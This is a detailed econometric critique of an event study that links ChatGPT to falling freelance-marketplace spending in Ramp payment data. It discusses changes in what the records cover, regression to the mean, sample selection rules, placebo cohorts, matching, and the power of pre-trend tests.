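No row is best in every column. An early baseline avoids the anticipatory cut but gives drift more time to build up. *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences* (Sant'Anna, 2025) states the general rule that relaxing the no-anticipation assumption requires assuming parallel trends for some of the pre-shock periods too. A long baseline averages out ordinary noise but is more likely to include an odd quarter. None of the baselines in the table does much to reduce drift, which accounts for 14 to 18 points in every row.

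The first half of 2022 is a sensible baseline, since anticipation is unlikely here and the fourth quarter of 2021 is known to be odd. A separate weakness is that Stevens also used the second quarter of 2022 to rank the firms. Reporting the drop with several baselines is good practice, but it can't show which baseline is right, because changing the baseline doesn't change the pattern of the coefficients.

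### A change in what the records cover

The explanations so far assume that the freelance share is measured accurately. But Stevens can only divide a firm's freelance spending by its spending through Ramp, and how customers used Ramp changed a great deal over these years.

Ramp began as a card company. It introduced its bill-payment product, Bill Pay, in October 2021, the first month of the quarter with the high coefficient, according to Increase, a firm that supplies its payment technology. CNBC reported at the launch that hundreds of clients had used the product in a pilot, so the records for the third quarter of 2021 must consist mostly of card spending. Ramp (2022) announced that Bill Pay's volume had doubled every month in 2021, and later in 2022 Ramp put it at more than $1 billion a year. Bank transfers make up 66% of spending in Stevens's data as a whole.

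Bills matter so much because they make up an estimated 75% of discretionary company spending, a figure Ramp quoted in its launch announcement. When a firm moves its bills onto Ramp, its freelance share falls as it would with real growth, even if the firm hasn't grown. For example, a hypothetical firm spends $100,000 a quarter, $25,000 of it by card, including $5,000 to Upwork. Its freelance share is 20% while it uses Ramp only for the card, and 5% once it pays its bills there too.

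Quarter effects do not remove this problem, even if every firm moves its bills at the same rate, because equal proportional changes again produce unequal changes in percentage points. If recorded spending quadruples everywhere, a group that starts at 20% falls to 5% and a group that starts at 2% falls to 0.5%, so the event study shows a drop of 13.5 points in the first group relative to the second.

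The most exposed firms may also have had the most bills left to move to Ramp. Stevens describes the top quartile as firms with at least 75% of their spending on marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, which may be a loose way of describing the top quarter of firms. If it is literal, many of these companies may have put one freelancer on a new Ramp card and paid for everything else through their bank. It is hard to believe that many sent three quarters of their whole budget to Upwork and its competitors. A firm had to spend $2,500 a month in 2021 to enter the sample, and at that level a single $1,900 freelance contract would put it above 75%. When the marketplace share starts that high, a small increase in coverage can lower it considerably. If the gap was 70 points, recorded spending would have to grow by only 27% to narrow it by 15 points.

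Another of Stevens's filters probably adds to the effect. He drops firms that spent less than $2,500 in the third quarter of 2025, so that businesses leaving Ramp don't look like businesses leaving freelancers. That is reasonable, but it also favors firms whose recorded spending held up or grew.

Bill Pay's timing also fits the early coefficient. In late 2021 few bills were on the platform, so freelance shares were high. By the first half of 2022 more bills had arrived, and the shares were lower. This would resemble a drift, except that the gap would be about the same in the third and fourth quarters of 2021, or slightly higher in the third, because Bill Pay was tiny in both. A third-quarter gap near zero would count against both this explanation and a straight drift.

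The growth also didn't stop early in the sample. Ramp reported $55 billion a year in card and bill payments in early 2025, up from $10 billion in January 2023. By August 2025 the figure was $100 billion, and Bill Pay had more than tripled in a year, according to FF News' *Ramp Reaches $1 Billion in Annualized Revenue* (2025). These totals include new customers, whom Stevens leaves out, so they greatly overstate the growth within his sample. But they make it likely that existing customers were still moving bills onto the platform in the quarter of the headline estimate.

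Extra recorded spending cannot explain why many firms stopped paying marketplaces altogether. But a change in coverage can add to a real fall. Suppose all the most exposed firms start with freelancers at 20% of their recorded spending. Half of them stop using freelancers, and the other half spend the same on them while their recorded totals double. The average share falls from 20% to 5%. Of the 15-point drop, 10 points come from the firms that stopped and 5 from the growth in recorded totals.

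The dollar figures are also a reason for caution about reading the fall in the marketplaces' share as a collapse in demand for them. Stevens considers whether marketplaces lost share only because firms spent more on other things, and rejects the idea because the growth of marketplace spending turned negative by the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. If marketplace dollars were still growing until then, any earlier fall in the overall share came from faster growth elsewhere. The most exposed firms could have been cutting back all along while larger firms spent more, but the total cannot show that. Upwork reported that client spending returned to growth in 2025 and that its revenue rose 2% that year to $787.8 million. Its accounts cover many clients outside Ramp, including new ones, so they don't contradict a fall among Ramp's older customers.

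Stevens could resolve much of this with the data he already has. The simplest reanalysis would keep the event study but divide each quarter's freelance dollars by the firm's average total spending in the first half of 2022. Because this denominator is fixed, bills that arrive later cannot lower the result. The coefficients would still be in percentage points of the firm's baseline spending, so readers could compare them directly with the 15-point drop. If the new drop were 6 points, the other 9 would be due to growth in recorded totals. Some firms with very small baselines would produce enormous ratios, so he would need to cap these or check that a few firms didn't account for the result.

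The same estimate would help explain the high quarter. If the late 2021 difference disappeared when spending was measured in dollars, it came from the denominator, but if it remained, the most exposed firms really had been buying more freelance work.

A fixed denominator also removes the effect of real growth. A firm that quadruples in size without hiring more freelancers may be using AI for the additional work, but the dollar estimate would count that as no effect. Card spending could help distinguish real growth from existing bills being moved onto Ramp, because it usually rises when a firm grows but doesn't change when the firm moves its bills. Stevens could also repeat the analysis for firms that never used Bill Pay. If their freelance share fell about as much as everyone else's, the arrival of bills on the platform could not be the main reason for the drop.

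## When exposure is measured by the outcome itself

Even if Ramp's records covered every dollar, the gap could have shrunk because Stevens ranks firms by the same freelance share that he then follows over time. Some firms in the top quartile in the second quarter of 2022 always rely on freelancers, but others were there because of an unusual quarter, perhaps one with a big website project. Their share would have fallen when the project ended, with or without ChatGPT. This is regression to the mean, in which firms picked for an unusually high value in one period tend to have lower values in other periods.

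### Ashenfelter's dip

Economists know the problem best from studies of job training, where it has the opposite sign. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter observed that people who joined training programmes had seen their earnings fall shortly before, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Park and Sasaki (2024), in *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences*, write that trainees typically earn less than other workers all the time, and that their earnings also fall temporarily just before they enter. Firm or worker effects in a regression remove the permanent difference but not the temporary one.

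Suppose a worker normally earns $2,000 a month. Her employer cuts her hours, her pay drops to $1,200, and she signs up for training. Six months later, her hours are back to normal and she earns $2,000 again. If we compare her pay now with her pay in the last month before training, the course appears to have raised it by $800 a month, even if she learned nothing.

The comparison group adds to the error. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, works through the simplest case, in which a worker's earnings without training vary independently from one period to the next. Trainees' earnings then rise on average after they enrol, even if training has no effect, because they enrolled after a bad period. Other workers' earnings fall on average, because people who were having a good period tended not to enrol. Subtracting this fall from the trainees' rise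 overstates the benefit of training by more than the rise alone would.

Fenaroli adapts Ashenfelter and David Card's 1985 formal model to a programme that admits everyone whose earnings fall below a threshold. Stevens's design has the same structure with the sign reversed. His top quartile consists of firms whose freelance share was above a threshold in one quarter, so their share should tend to fall afterwards, and the bottom quartile's should tend to rise. The false effect is therefore a drop, as a real effect of AI would be.

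### How large the false drop can be

Leave aside the quarter effects, which cancel between groups, and write a firm's freelance share without ChatGPT as a permanent part plus a temporary part:

$$Y_{it} = p_i + u_{it}$$

The two parts are unrelated. The size of the false drop depends on $\lambda$, the temporary part's share of the variance between firms in any one quarter, and $\rho$, the temporary part's correlation from one quarter to the next. Over $h$ quarters, this correlation is $\rho^{h}$.

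Let $b$ be the ranking quarter. For each extra point of freelance share that a firm had in that quarter, its share $h$ quarters away tends to be higher by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y_{ib},\,Y_{i,b+h})}{\text{Var}(Y_{ib})} = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\rho^{|h|}$$

The permanent part of the difference, $1-\lambda$, is still there in full. Of the temporary part, only the fraction $\rho^{|h|}$ is left. If the ranking quarter is also the baseline, the firm started with exactly one extra point, so subtracting 1 gives the false coefficient per point of exposure:

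$$\beta_h = -\lambda\,(1-\rho^{|h|})$$

For a comparison of groups, multiply by the gap between them in the ranking quarter. (This is exact if reversion is proportional all the way up the ranking, and otherwise an approximation.)

Suppose that $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.5$, which are invented values, and that the top and bottom groups were 40 points apart in the second quarter of 2022. Ten of those 40 points are temporary. The table shows what an event study would find if ChatGPT had no effect.

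| Quarter | Quarters from ranking | Gap | Coefficient, Q2 2022 baseline | Coefficient, Q1–Q2 2022 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 3 | 31.25 | −8.75 | −6.25 |
| Q4 2021 | 2 | 32.5 | −7.5 | −5 |
| Q1 2022 | 1 | 35 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Q2 2022 | 0 | 40 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Q3 2022 | 1 | 35 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Q4 2022 | 2 | 32.5 | −7.5 | −5 |
| Q1 2023 | 3 | 31.25 | −8.75 | −6.25 |
| Q3 2025 | 13 | 30 | −10 | −7.5 |

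The false drop settles at 10 points when the ranking quarter is the baseline. Stevens's two-quarter baseline reduces it to 7.5 points, because the gap was already 5 points smaller in the first quarter of 2022. The drop is permanent in both cases, so its persistence isn't evidence against this explanation.

With the same $\rho$ and baseline, the temporary gap would have to be 20 points to produce all of the 15 points that Stevens reports. If the groups were 40 points apart, half of the variance between firms would have to be temporary, which seems like a lot. But if Stevens's cut-offs of 75% and 25% of spending are literal, the groups could easily be 75 points apart, and then a little over a quarter of the variance would be enough.

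The timing partly supports Stevens. In the table, most of the false drop occurs by early 2023, whereas he reports effects that built up gradually. Regression to the mean can also be gradual, but only if the temporary part fades slowly. At $\rho = 0.9$, half of the temporary part remains after six and a half quarters, and the false drop would still be growing in 2024.

Stevens could estimate both numbers from quarters before ChatGPT. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between firms' shares in the first and second quarters of 2022, and $r_2$ the correlation between the fourth quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. In this model,

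$$\rho = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{1 - r_1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 - r_1}{1-\rho}$$

The invented values above correspond to correlations of 0.875 and 0.8125. They imply a false drop of 7.5 points, even though many researchers would take correlations that high to mean that firms' freelance shares are stable. The odd fourth quarter of 2021 would distort the estimate of $r_2$, so he should also check that estimate against the third quarter.

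### A peak at the ranking quarter

A firm with an unusually high share in the second quarter of 2022 probably had a lower share in 2021, just as it probably did afterward. The formula therefore depends on how far a quarter is from the ranking quarter, not on whether it comes before or after. In the table, the gap peaks in the second quarter of 2022 and shrinks on both sides.

Stevens found the opposite in the fourth quarter of 2021, when the gap was higher than in the baseline. Simple regression to the mean therefore can't explain the high quarter, but it may still be present. Suppose the coefficient for that quarter was +2, and regression to the mean contributed −5 to it. Whatever raised the top group's spending in late 2021 must then have raised the gap by 7 points, not 2. That increase would have hidden the low coefficient that normally indicates regression to the mean.

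The symmetry has one exception. The formula assumes that temporary spending varied equally in every quarter. If an unusually large number of firms began big projects in late 2021, some would still have been winding them down the following spring, and the ranking would have put those firms near the top. The gap could then be higher in the fourth quarter of 2021 than in the baseline and still fall further.

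The coefficient for the third quarter of 2021 would again help distinguish regression to the mean from a plain spike or a downward drift. Of the three, only regression to the mean would put it well below zero, at −6.25 in the example.

Another check compares quarters at equal distances from the ranking. The first and third quarters of 2022 are both one quarter away, so regression to the mean alone would make their gaps equal, whatever $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are. If the gap was clearly smaller in the third quarter, something else had begun to close it before ChatGPT. The fourth quarters of 2021 and 2022 also make a pair, and they share a season. The third quarter of 2021 pairs with the first quarter of 2023, which was ChatGPT's first full quarter. Stevens's data don't go back far enough to pair any later quarter.

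Extending the pre-shock trend and subtracting it would make the false drop larger. Haanwinckel (2026), in *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?*, warns against this correction because a smooth trend fits the pattern created by regression to the mean badly. In minimum-wage studies, the most exposed regions are those with unusually low wages, so regression to the mean produces a V centred on the reference period. Stevens's firms would produce an upside-down V. A straight line through the four coefficients in the table up to the second quarter of 2022 rises by almost 3 points a quarter. Extending that line to the third quarter of 2025 and subtracting it would turn a false drop of 7.5 points into one of about 46.

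### Exposure built from pre-reform wages

Haanwinckel studies minimum-wage designs like Card's, which rank regions by the fraction of workers who previously earned less than the new minimum. A region can rank high because it is poor or because it had a bad year. If it had a bad year, its wages would have recovered anyway, and the recovery looks like an effect of the minimum wage.

Haanwinckel measured the error in simulations based on US states. When regions differed only in permanent ways, the estimated effect on the median wage was about 0.9%, close to the true 0.7%. Haanwinckel then let regional wages shift over time, with a correlation of 0.894 between the first and last periods, matching that of average wages in US states between 1989 and 2004. The true effect stayed the same, but the estimate rose to about 3.7%. In a placebo version with no minimum wage increase, the estimate was still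 about 2.9%.

The estimate was five times the true effect despite a fairly high correlation, because the true effect was small compared with ordinary movements in regional wages. Stevens's estimate is much larger, so most of it would remain after subtracting a false drop of a few points.

An obvious response is to rank on an average of several quarters, in which a single odd quarter counts for less. Haanwinckel proves that this reduces the bias but can also hide it. Suppose that the temporary parts don't persist, and the ranking uses the average of all $m$ pre-shock quarters. Each of those quarters contributed equally to the ranking, so luck inflates the gap by the same amount in all of them. The pre-shock coefficients are then exactly zero. After the shock the inflation disappears, and the false coefficient per point of exposure is

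$$-\frac{\lambda/m}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda/m}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, a 40-point gap and a ranking based on four quarters, the false drop is 3.1 points, compared with 10 if the ranking uses one quarter. But the event study shows a flat line before the shock and a drop immediately after it, which most readers would accept as proof of an effect.

If the temporary parts do persist, the line before the shock is nearly flat. Haanwinckel shows that with three pre-shock periods, the earliest coefficient is zero, and the false effect in the first period after the shock is always more than three times the size of the middle pre-shock coefficient. At $\rho = 0.5$, it is 3.5 times as large. A small pre-trend followed by a much larger drop can therefore come entirely from regression to the mean.

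Haanwinckel recommends building the exposure measure from a single pre-reform year when testing for pre-trends, so that the problem is visible. By that standard, Stevens chose well by ranking on a single quarter. This makes the bias larger than averaging several quarters would, but readers might have seen it in the 2021 coefficients if nothing else had disturbed them.

### Firms that had to be buying

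Stevens also requires firms to have paid a freelance marketplace in both baseline quarters, so a firm can have a freelance share of zero in 2021 or 2023 but not in the baseline. A firm that buys freelance work only occasionally therefore enters the sample at a time when it is buying.

As an invented example, suppose every firm uses freelancers in a random 80% of quarters. In those quarters, heavy users spend 20% of their budget on freelancers and light users spend 2%, so their long-run averages are 16% and 1.6%. The rule guarantees baseline shares of 20% and 2%. Outside the baseline, the average falls by 4 points for heavy users and 0.4 points for light users, so the event study shows a false drop of 3.6 points. Occasional buying is one reason a firm's share is temporary, so this false drop overlaps with the one calculated earlier and should not be added to it.

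The same rule affects the finding that more than half of the firms using freelancers in 2022 have stopped. Stevens compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, and every firm in that comparison starts as a buyer, so the number of buyers can only stay the same or fall. Some firms would stop using freelancers in any three-year period, and Stevens does not report how often that happens in normal times.

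In a later update from Ramp, *What the jobs report won't show*, Moretti (2026) reports that 58.5% had stopped by the first quarter of 2026, eight percentage points more than in the second quarter of 2025, which puts the earlier figure at 50.5%. If the same fraction of the remaining users stops each quarter, losing 50.5% of them in 12 quarters implies a rate of about 5.7% a quarter. The rise from 50.5% to 58.5% over the next three quarters implies about the same rate.

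Moretti presents the eight-point rise as part of an acceleration, but these figures fit a constant rate. The marketplaces' share of total spending did fall somewhat faster in the latest two quarters, from 0.14% to 0.10%. A constant rate doesn't rule out an effect of AI, since ChatGPT may have raised the rate in late 2022 and kept it there. The size of any such effect depends on the rate before ChatGPT. If 5% of users were already stopping each quarter, about 46% would have stopped within three years even without AI. If the normal rate was 2%, only about 22% would have.

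Stevens could roughly estimate the normal rate from his own data by taking the firms that paid a marketplace in both the third and fourth quarters of 2021 and counting what share paid nothing in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. At 5.7% a quarter, that share would be about 16%. A marketplace with older records could do better by counting how many of its clients from early 2016 had stopped buying by early 2019.

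Comparing stopping rates between groups can also mislead, as *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (Ahn and Kasahara, 2026) shows for yes/no outcomes in general. Suppose that in every group 10% of users stop each quarter and 5% of non-users start. The share of users falls from 100% to 90% in a group made up entirely of users, and from 50% to 47.5% in a group where half are users. The difference-in-differences is −7.5 points, even though the stopping and starting rates are the same in both groups.

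Ahn and Kasahara's main example is a 2003 Norwegian reform that changed patent law for university inventors. Just before the reform, these inventors patented at nearly twice the rate of other inventors, so their rate had more room to fall. An ordinary difference-in-differences showed a 4.5-point decline in their patenting rate. Ahn and Kasahara instead took the rates at which other inventors started and stopped patenting and applied them to the university inventors' starting point, while allowing for hidden types of inventor with different rates. They found no significant change.

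Stevens's sample rule causes trouble elsewhere, but it would help in an event study of whether firms pay a marketplace at all. Every firm in the sample was a user in the second quarter of 2022, so all the exposure groups would start from the same point, 100%. The study would still require the assumption that heavy and light users normally stop at the same rate. That is doubtful, since a firm that spends 1% of its budget on freelancers can probably give them up more easily than one that spends 60%.

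### Changing the ranking

If Stevens ranked firms on an earlier quarter, part of the temporary gap would disappear before the baseline. In Fenaroli's model, selection takes place one period before the baseline. A fraction $\rho$ of the original temporary gap survives until the baseline, and a fraction $1-\rho$ of that disappears in the next period, so the bias in the first period after the shock is $\rho(1-\rho)$ times the original gap. The rest eventually disappears too, so ranking firms $k$ periods before the baseline produces a long-run false drop of $\rho^k$ times the original gap.

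The earliest quarter available to Stevens is the third quarter of 2021. With a temporary gap of 10 points and $\rho = 0.5$, ranking firms on that quarter and keeping his baseline would reduce the false drop from 7.5 points to 1.9. With $\rho = 0.9$, the drop would shrink only from 7.0 points to 5.8. Ranking earlier also lets some of the reversion happen before the shock, where it can show up in the coefficients. But Stevens has fewer firms in 2021, most of their bills were not yet on Ramp, and a 2021 ranking is a poorer guide to which firms depended on freelancers when ChatGPT appeared.

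A more thorough solution is to use an exposure measure that doesn't come from the firm's own outcome. In Haanwinckel's general formula, the bias depends on how strongly the exposure measure is related to the temporary parts of the outcome. An unrelated measure produces no regression to the mean, however noisy the outcome is. Stevens could rank each firm by the average freelance share of the other firms in its industry. If he knew which occupations each firm employs or hires, he could also use a published index of how well AI can do the tasks in each occupation, and he cites several. An industry average would give a weaker contrast between firms, because two firms in the same industry may use freelancers very differently. It can also be temporarily high, for instance if all advertising agencies had a boom in the spring of 2022.

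Stevens could also keep his ranking and measure normal reversion with a placebo cohort, a set of firms picked in the same way at an earlier date. He would rank firms on the fourth quarter of 2021, keep only those with marketplace spending in both the third and fourth quarters, use those two quarters as the baseline, and follow the gap to the third quarter of 2022. ChatGPT can't have affected any of these quarters. With the invented values used above, the placebo gap would fall by 6.25 points, most of the eventual 7.5. He could then subtract the placebo drop from the real drop the same number of quarters after the ranking. Haanwinckel notes that Christian Dustmann and colleagues (2021) similarly used pre-reform data to estimate and control for regression to the mean among workers in their study of Germany's minimum wage.

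The only placebo cohort in Stevens's data would be ranked on the quarter that looks odd. If a surge of temporary projects caused the high spending in late 2021, the placebo cohort would contain more temporary heavy users than the real one and would overstate normal reversion. The arrival of bills on Ramp would probably also inflate its estimate of reversion. A large placebo drop would therefore be hard to interpret, though a small one would still be reassuring.

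### Matching on past outcomes

Researchers often deal with unequal starting points by matching exposed units to unexposed units that had the same outcome before the shock. Stevens can't match on the freelance share in the second quarter of 2022 because that share defines his groups, so no top-quartile firm has a counterpart with the same share in the bottom quartile.

Matching on an earlier share would be possible but harmful. Suppose two firms both spent 20% on freelancers in the third quarter of 2021, but in the second quarter of 2022 one spent 40% and the other still spent 20%. The difference between them is recent, and much of it is likely to be temporary. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.5$, about 58% of the difference between such firms would eventually vanish, compared with 25% for unmatched firms.

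When exposure is measured with something other than the outcome, matching becomes viable, but economists disagree about whether it helps. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021) explains that matching on past outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates bias in others through regression to the mean.

Matching on the past outcome helps when that outcome is why the groups differ. If a training programme admits people because they earned little last month, others who earned equally little should recover equally well. Matching does harm when the groups have different permanent levels. Suppose advertising agencies normally spend 30% of their budgets on freelancers and manufacturers 6%, and a researcher matches agencies and manufacturers that both spent 15%. Most of those agencies were having a low quarter and most of those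 manufacturers a high one, so afterwards the agencies' share rises and the manufacturers' falls. If agencies are the more exposed group, these shifts would hide a real drop.

Park and Sasaki compare matching, difference-in-differences, and a hybrid that applies difference-in-differences to matched units. They show that the three methods rest on different assumptions, none of which implies another, so the hybrid is not necessarily the safest choice. In four data sets on job training and education, matching gave the lowest estimates and difference-in-differences the highest. Compared with results from randomised experiments, which were available for some of the training studies, matching understated the benefit and difference-in-differences overstated it, although the latter came closest.

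The order of the estimates follows from selection on low outcomes and the condition that outcomes don't grow explosively. If any one of the three assumptions is true, the true effect lies between the matching estimate and the difference-in-differences estimate. For firms picked for high spending, the order reverses, so difference-in-differences would tend to give the largest drop and matching the smallest. Reporting both estimates would give readers a useful range.

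The truth can fall outside that range if none of the assumptions holds. Zhang describes a case in which enrolment depends on both people's permanent earning power and their last earnings. In that case, if two people earned the same last month, the one who enrols tends to have higher permanent earnings and to have had worse luck. Her earnings will recover more, and matching on last month's earnings doesn't remove that difference.

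The choice of which past characteristics to match on also matters. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation in a Social Program*, found that changes in whether people were working or looking for work, rather than changes in earnings, drove participation in training. Matching people on their estimated probability of taking part, or combining those probabilities with difference-in-differences, removed much of the selection bias. The equivalent for firms would be to find out why some were buying so much freelance work in early 2022, such as a recent fundraising round or a product launch, and to compare firms in the same situation.

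Zhang's solution is to match units on both their recent outcomes and their whole earlier history, since permanent traits affect every period while temporary shocks fade. Zhang applied it to US family planning programmes, which were more likely to reach counties with high birth rates. The method found larger reductions in births than difference-in-differences did, even though regression to the mean alone would exaggerate the fall in such counties. Correcting for past outcomes therefore does not always make an estimated effect smaller. However, the method needs a long record from before the shock, and Stevens has at most five quarters for each firm.

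## Tests for pre-trends and what they can detect

A test for pre-trends can find one when only sampling noise moved the gap, or miss a real movement large enough to explain the later drop. Both errors matter for Stevens, whose data include one significant early quarter and very few others to compare it with.

### Plotting the group averages

The first check is to plot each group's average outcome over time, before subtracting one group from another. In the World Bank's *An Adversarial or “Long and Squiggly” Test*, the economist David McKenzie uses four invented charts to show what this adds. Two would give identical event-study coefficients, but the groups start at similar levels in one and far apart in the other. McKenzie trusts the chart with similar starting levels more, for the same reason that Kahn-Lang and Lang want unequal starting levels explained.

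In another two charts, the gap between the groups stays the same throughout ten pre-shock periods. Both groups follow straight lines in the first chart and rise and fall together in the second. McKenzie finds the second chart far more convincing. Unrelated series often share a straight trend, but they rarely share a set of sudden jumps.

In the payments study, the raw averages would show whether the gap was high in the fourth quarter of 2021 because the most exposed firms' freelance share rose or the least exposed firms' share fell. They would also show whether the most exposed firms' share started nearer 20% or 80%. But the groups have different freelance shares by design, and the four quarters up to mid-2022 are too few to show whether they respond to shocks in the same way.

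McKenzie adds that matching can produce groups whose averages move together. But if researchers match on the outcome, the averages will agree before the shock partly because of the matching. He cites a study of electricity use in Illinois that avoids this problem. The study matched communities on their usage in 2008 and 2009, then checked that the matched groups still moved together in 2010 and early 2011, a period not used in the matching.

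### Four tests of the pre-shock coefficients

The most common formal test checks each coefficient separately. Researchers divide the coefficient by its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, to get a t-statistic. The coefficient is significant at the 5% level if the t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

A joint test covers all the coefficients together. If their errors are independent, its statistic is the sum of the squared t-statistics. A slope test fits a straight line through the coefficients and tests whether the line's slope differs from zero. For a false-date test, a form of placebo test, the researcher discards the data from after the real shock, pretends that the shock came earlier, and estimates the change between the quarters before and after the false date.

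The table applies all four tests to invented data. There are seven pre-shock quarters, and their average is the baseline. Each quarter's gap has a standard error of 1 point. The false date falls after the fourth of these quarters. The entries are the absolute test statistics each pattern would produce without noise, and those above the critical value are in bold.

| Pattern before the shock | Largest single t-statistic (critical value 1.96) | Joint statistic (12.6) | Slope t-statistic (1.96) | False-date t-statistic (1.96) |
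|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-point spike in quarter 4 | **3.2** | 10.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Drift of 0.4 points a quarter | 1.3 | 4.5 | **2.1** | 1.8 |
| Scattered highs and lows of 1.6 points | 1.7 | **15.4** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2-point step down after quarter 4 | 1.2 | 6.9 | **2.3** | **2.6** |

The joint test misses the spike because including the six ordinary quarters raises the critical value but adds little to the test statistic. The joint test works best when many coefficients are moderately far from zero and none is significant alone.

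The slope test misses the spike completely because a spike in the middle of the window leaves the slope at zero, however high it is. The same spike in the last quarter would give a slope of 0.375 points a quarter, with a t-statistic of 2.0, and look like a drift. In the payments study, the high quarter is near the middle of the four quarters up to mid-2022. A 1.7-point spike there, with the other three quarters normal, would give a slope of only −0.17 points a quarter, compared with −1.1 for a straight drift that reached the same height in that quarter.

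The false-date test averages several quarters on each side of the false date, which reduces noise. This makes it good at finding a lasting step, such as the one that might follow if many firms moved their bills onto Ramp at about the same time. But averaging also dilutes a spike, and the test can miss a step if the researcher picks the wrong date.

### False alarms

When the true coefficients are all zero, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a significant result, so a researcher who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. Stevens compares three exposure groups with the lowest one and has two quarters before the baseline, which makes six tests. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

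$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

or about 26%. The six tests share a comparison group and a baseline, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one is somewhat lower.

Bringing the overall chance of a false alarm across the six tests back to 5% would require a t-statistic of about 2.6 instead of 1.96. A t-statistic of 2.1 for the fourth quarter of 2021 would therefore be weak evidence of anything unusual, whereas one of 4 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The group with the significant result also matters, because it is the most exposed group, which produces the headline drop. Only two of the six tests concern that group, and the chance of a false alarm in those two is about 10%.

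The high quarter does not threaten the study's conclusion if it was only noise. If the noise is independent and equally large in every quarter, a coefficient that is 3 points too high by chance goes with a baseline that is, on average, 1 point too low. That would make the later drop look 1 point smaller than it was.

False alarms are much more common in studies with more pre-shock periods. Abadie and colleagues simulated divorce rates in 48 US states and tested 14 pre-shock coefficients one at a time. Even when parallel trends held, at least one coefficient was significant in 43% of the simulations.

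The recommended threshold is a stricter one called the sup-t critical value. The researcher simulates many sets of coefficients with true values of zero and the same correlations as the real ones, records the largest t-statistic in each set, and uses the 95th percentile of these maximums as the threshold. The test still depends on the single largest deviation, so it is better suited to detecting a spike than the joint test is. In the simulations it cut the false alarm rate to 15%. The rate stayed above 5% because the standard errors were too small, a common problem when few states contribute to a coefficient. A resampling method called the wild bootstrap lowered the rate to 5%, but that test caught only 31% of true drifts, compared with 50% for the ordinary sup-t test.

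### Violations that the tests miss

The power of a pre-trend test is the probability that it detects a violation of a given size. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined the power of these tests in published research. He searched three leading economics journals for papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that used the phrase "event study" and found 70 with an event-study chart. He could analyse only 12 of them. He could not get the data to reproduce the main chart for 43, and the other 15 reported no standard errors, had no pre-shock baseline or made no causal claim.

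All 12 papers included charts that let readers check the coefficients one at a time. Only one reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Three had at least one significant pre-shock coefficient, so Stevens is not unusual in presenting a result despite having one.

For each paper, Roth kept the number of periods and the precision of the estimates, and simulated coefficients assuming the gap drifted along a straight line. He chose the slope so that the usual test, a test for any individually significant pre-shock coefficient, would detect the drift half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect after the shock should miss the true effect only 5% of the time. In the median paper, it missed about 45% of the time. In the worst case, a study of the abolition of serfdom in Russia, it missed 76% of the time.

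The problem remained at 80% power, because a drift has to be steeper for the test to detect it that often. The bias from these drifts was often about as large as the effect the original paper reported, and sometimes larger.

Roth explains the low power with a simple case that has one period before the baseline and one after it, equally precise coefficients, a linear drift and no true effect. The drift moves the two coefficients equally far from zero in opposite directions, so they are equally likely to be significant. If the test detects the drift half of the time, the later coefficient will also show a false effect half of the time, which is ten times the 5% error rate the researcher expects.

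The imbalance grows with more periods after the shock. In the earlier example of a straight drift with no effect of AI, the coefficient was +1.7 in the fourth quarter of 2021 and −15 in the third quarter of 2025. If both had a standard error of 0.85 points, the early one would be significant only about half the time, while the later one would be nearly 18 standard errors below zero and significant practically every time.

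A true coefficient has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. Stevens would need a standard error of about 0.6 points to have that chance of detecting this drift in the fourth quarter of 2021. He found a significant difference in that quarter, and low power is no reason to dismiss it. Low power matters more for the third quarter, where an insignificant coefficient would not show that the gap was normal.

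Roth points out that the 12 papers he examined had already passed peer review, which may favour studies whose tests have too little power to find a problem. His main results also assume that the drift continues at a constant rate. A drift that speeds up is harder to detect before it biases the estimates, while one that slows down is easier to detect because it is steepest before the shock, when researchers can check for it. A long drift in the payments study would probably have slowed as the freelance share approached zero.

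### Studies that pass the test

Even when a test catches half of all drifts, the bias can be worse among the studies that pass than among all studies. An example is the earlier case with one period before the baseline and one after, now with a gap that drifts downwards and no true effect. Each coefficient has a standard error of 1 point, and the true values are +1.96 before the baseline and −1.96 after it.

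About half of the possible samples pass the pre-trend test. In those samples, the early coefficient averages 1.16, smaller than it should be, because of chance. Often the gap happened to be too high in the baseline quarter, which lowers every coefficient, including the later one. The false drop in these samples therefore averages 2.36 points, 20% more than the drift alone produces.

Roth's general formula for one pre-shock and one post-shock coefficient is

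$$E[\hat\beta_{\text{post}} \mid \text{pass}] = \tau + \delta + c\,\big(E[\hat\beta_{\text{pre}} \mid \text{pass}] - \beta_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where hats mark estimates, $\tau$ is the true effect and $\delta$ is the untreated movement. The factor $c$ is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the early one. In the example it is 0.5, so the last term is 0.5 × (1.16 − 1.96) = −0.4.

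In the 12 papers, with drifts that the test detected half of the time, passing the test increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48% and the bias in the effect in the first period after the shock by up to 103%. The bias in the average effect grew in ten papers and shrank in two. If parallel trends holds, passing a two-sided test adds no bias.

Roth proves that passing a pre-trends test always makes the bias worse if the untreated gap keeps moving in one direction and the coefficients are equally noisy and positively correlated. But passing tends to shrink the false drop caused by regression to the mean when researchers rank firms by their spending in the baseline quarter, because the false coefficients are then negative both before and after that quarter. The samples that pass are those in which chance raised the early coefficients toward zero, and this tends to raise the later ones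 too.

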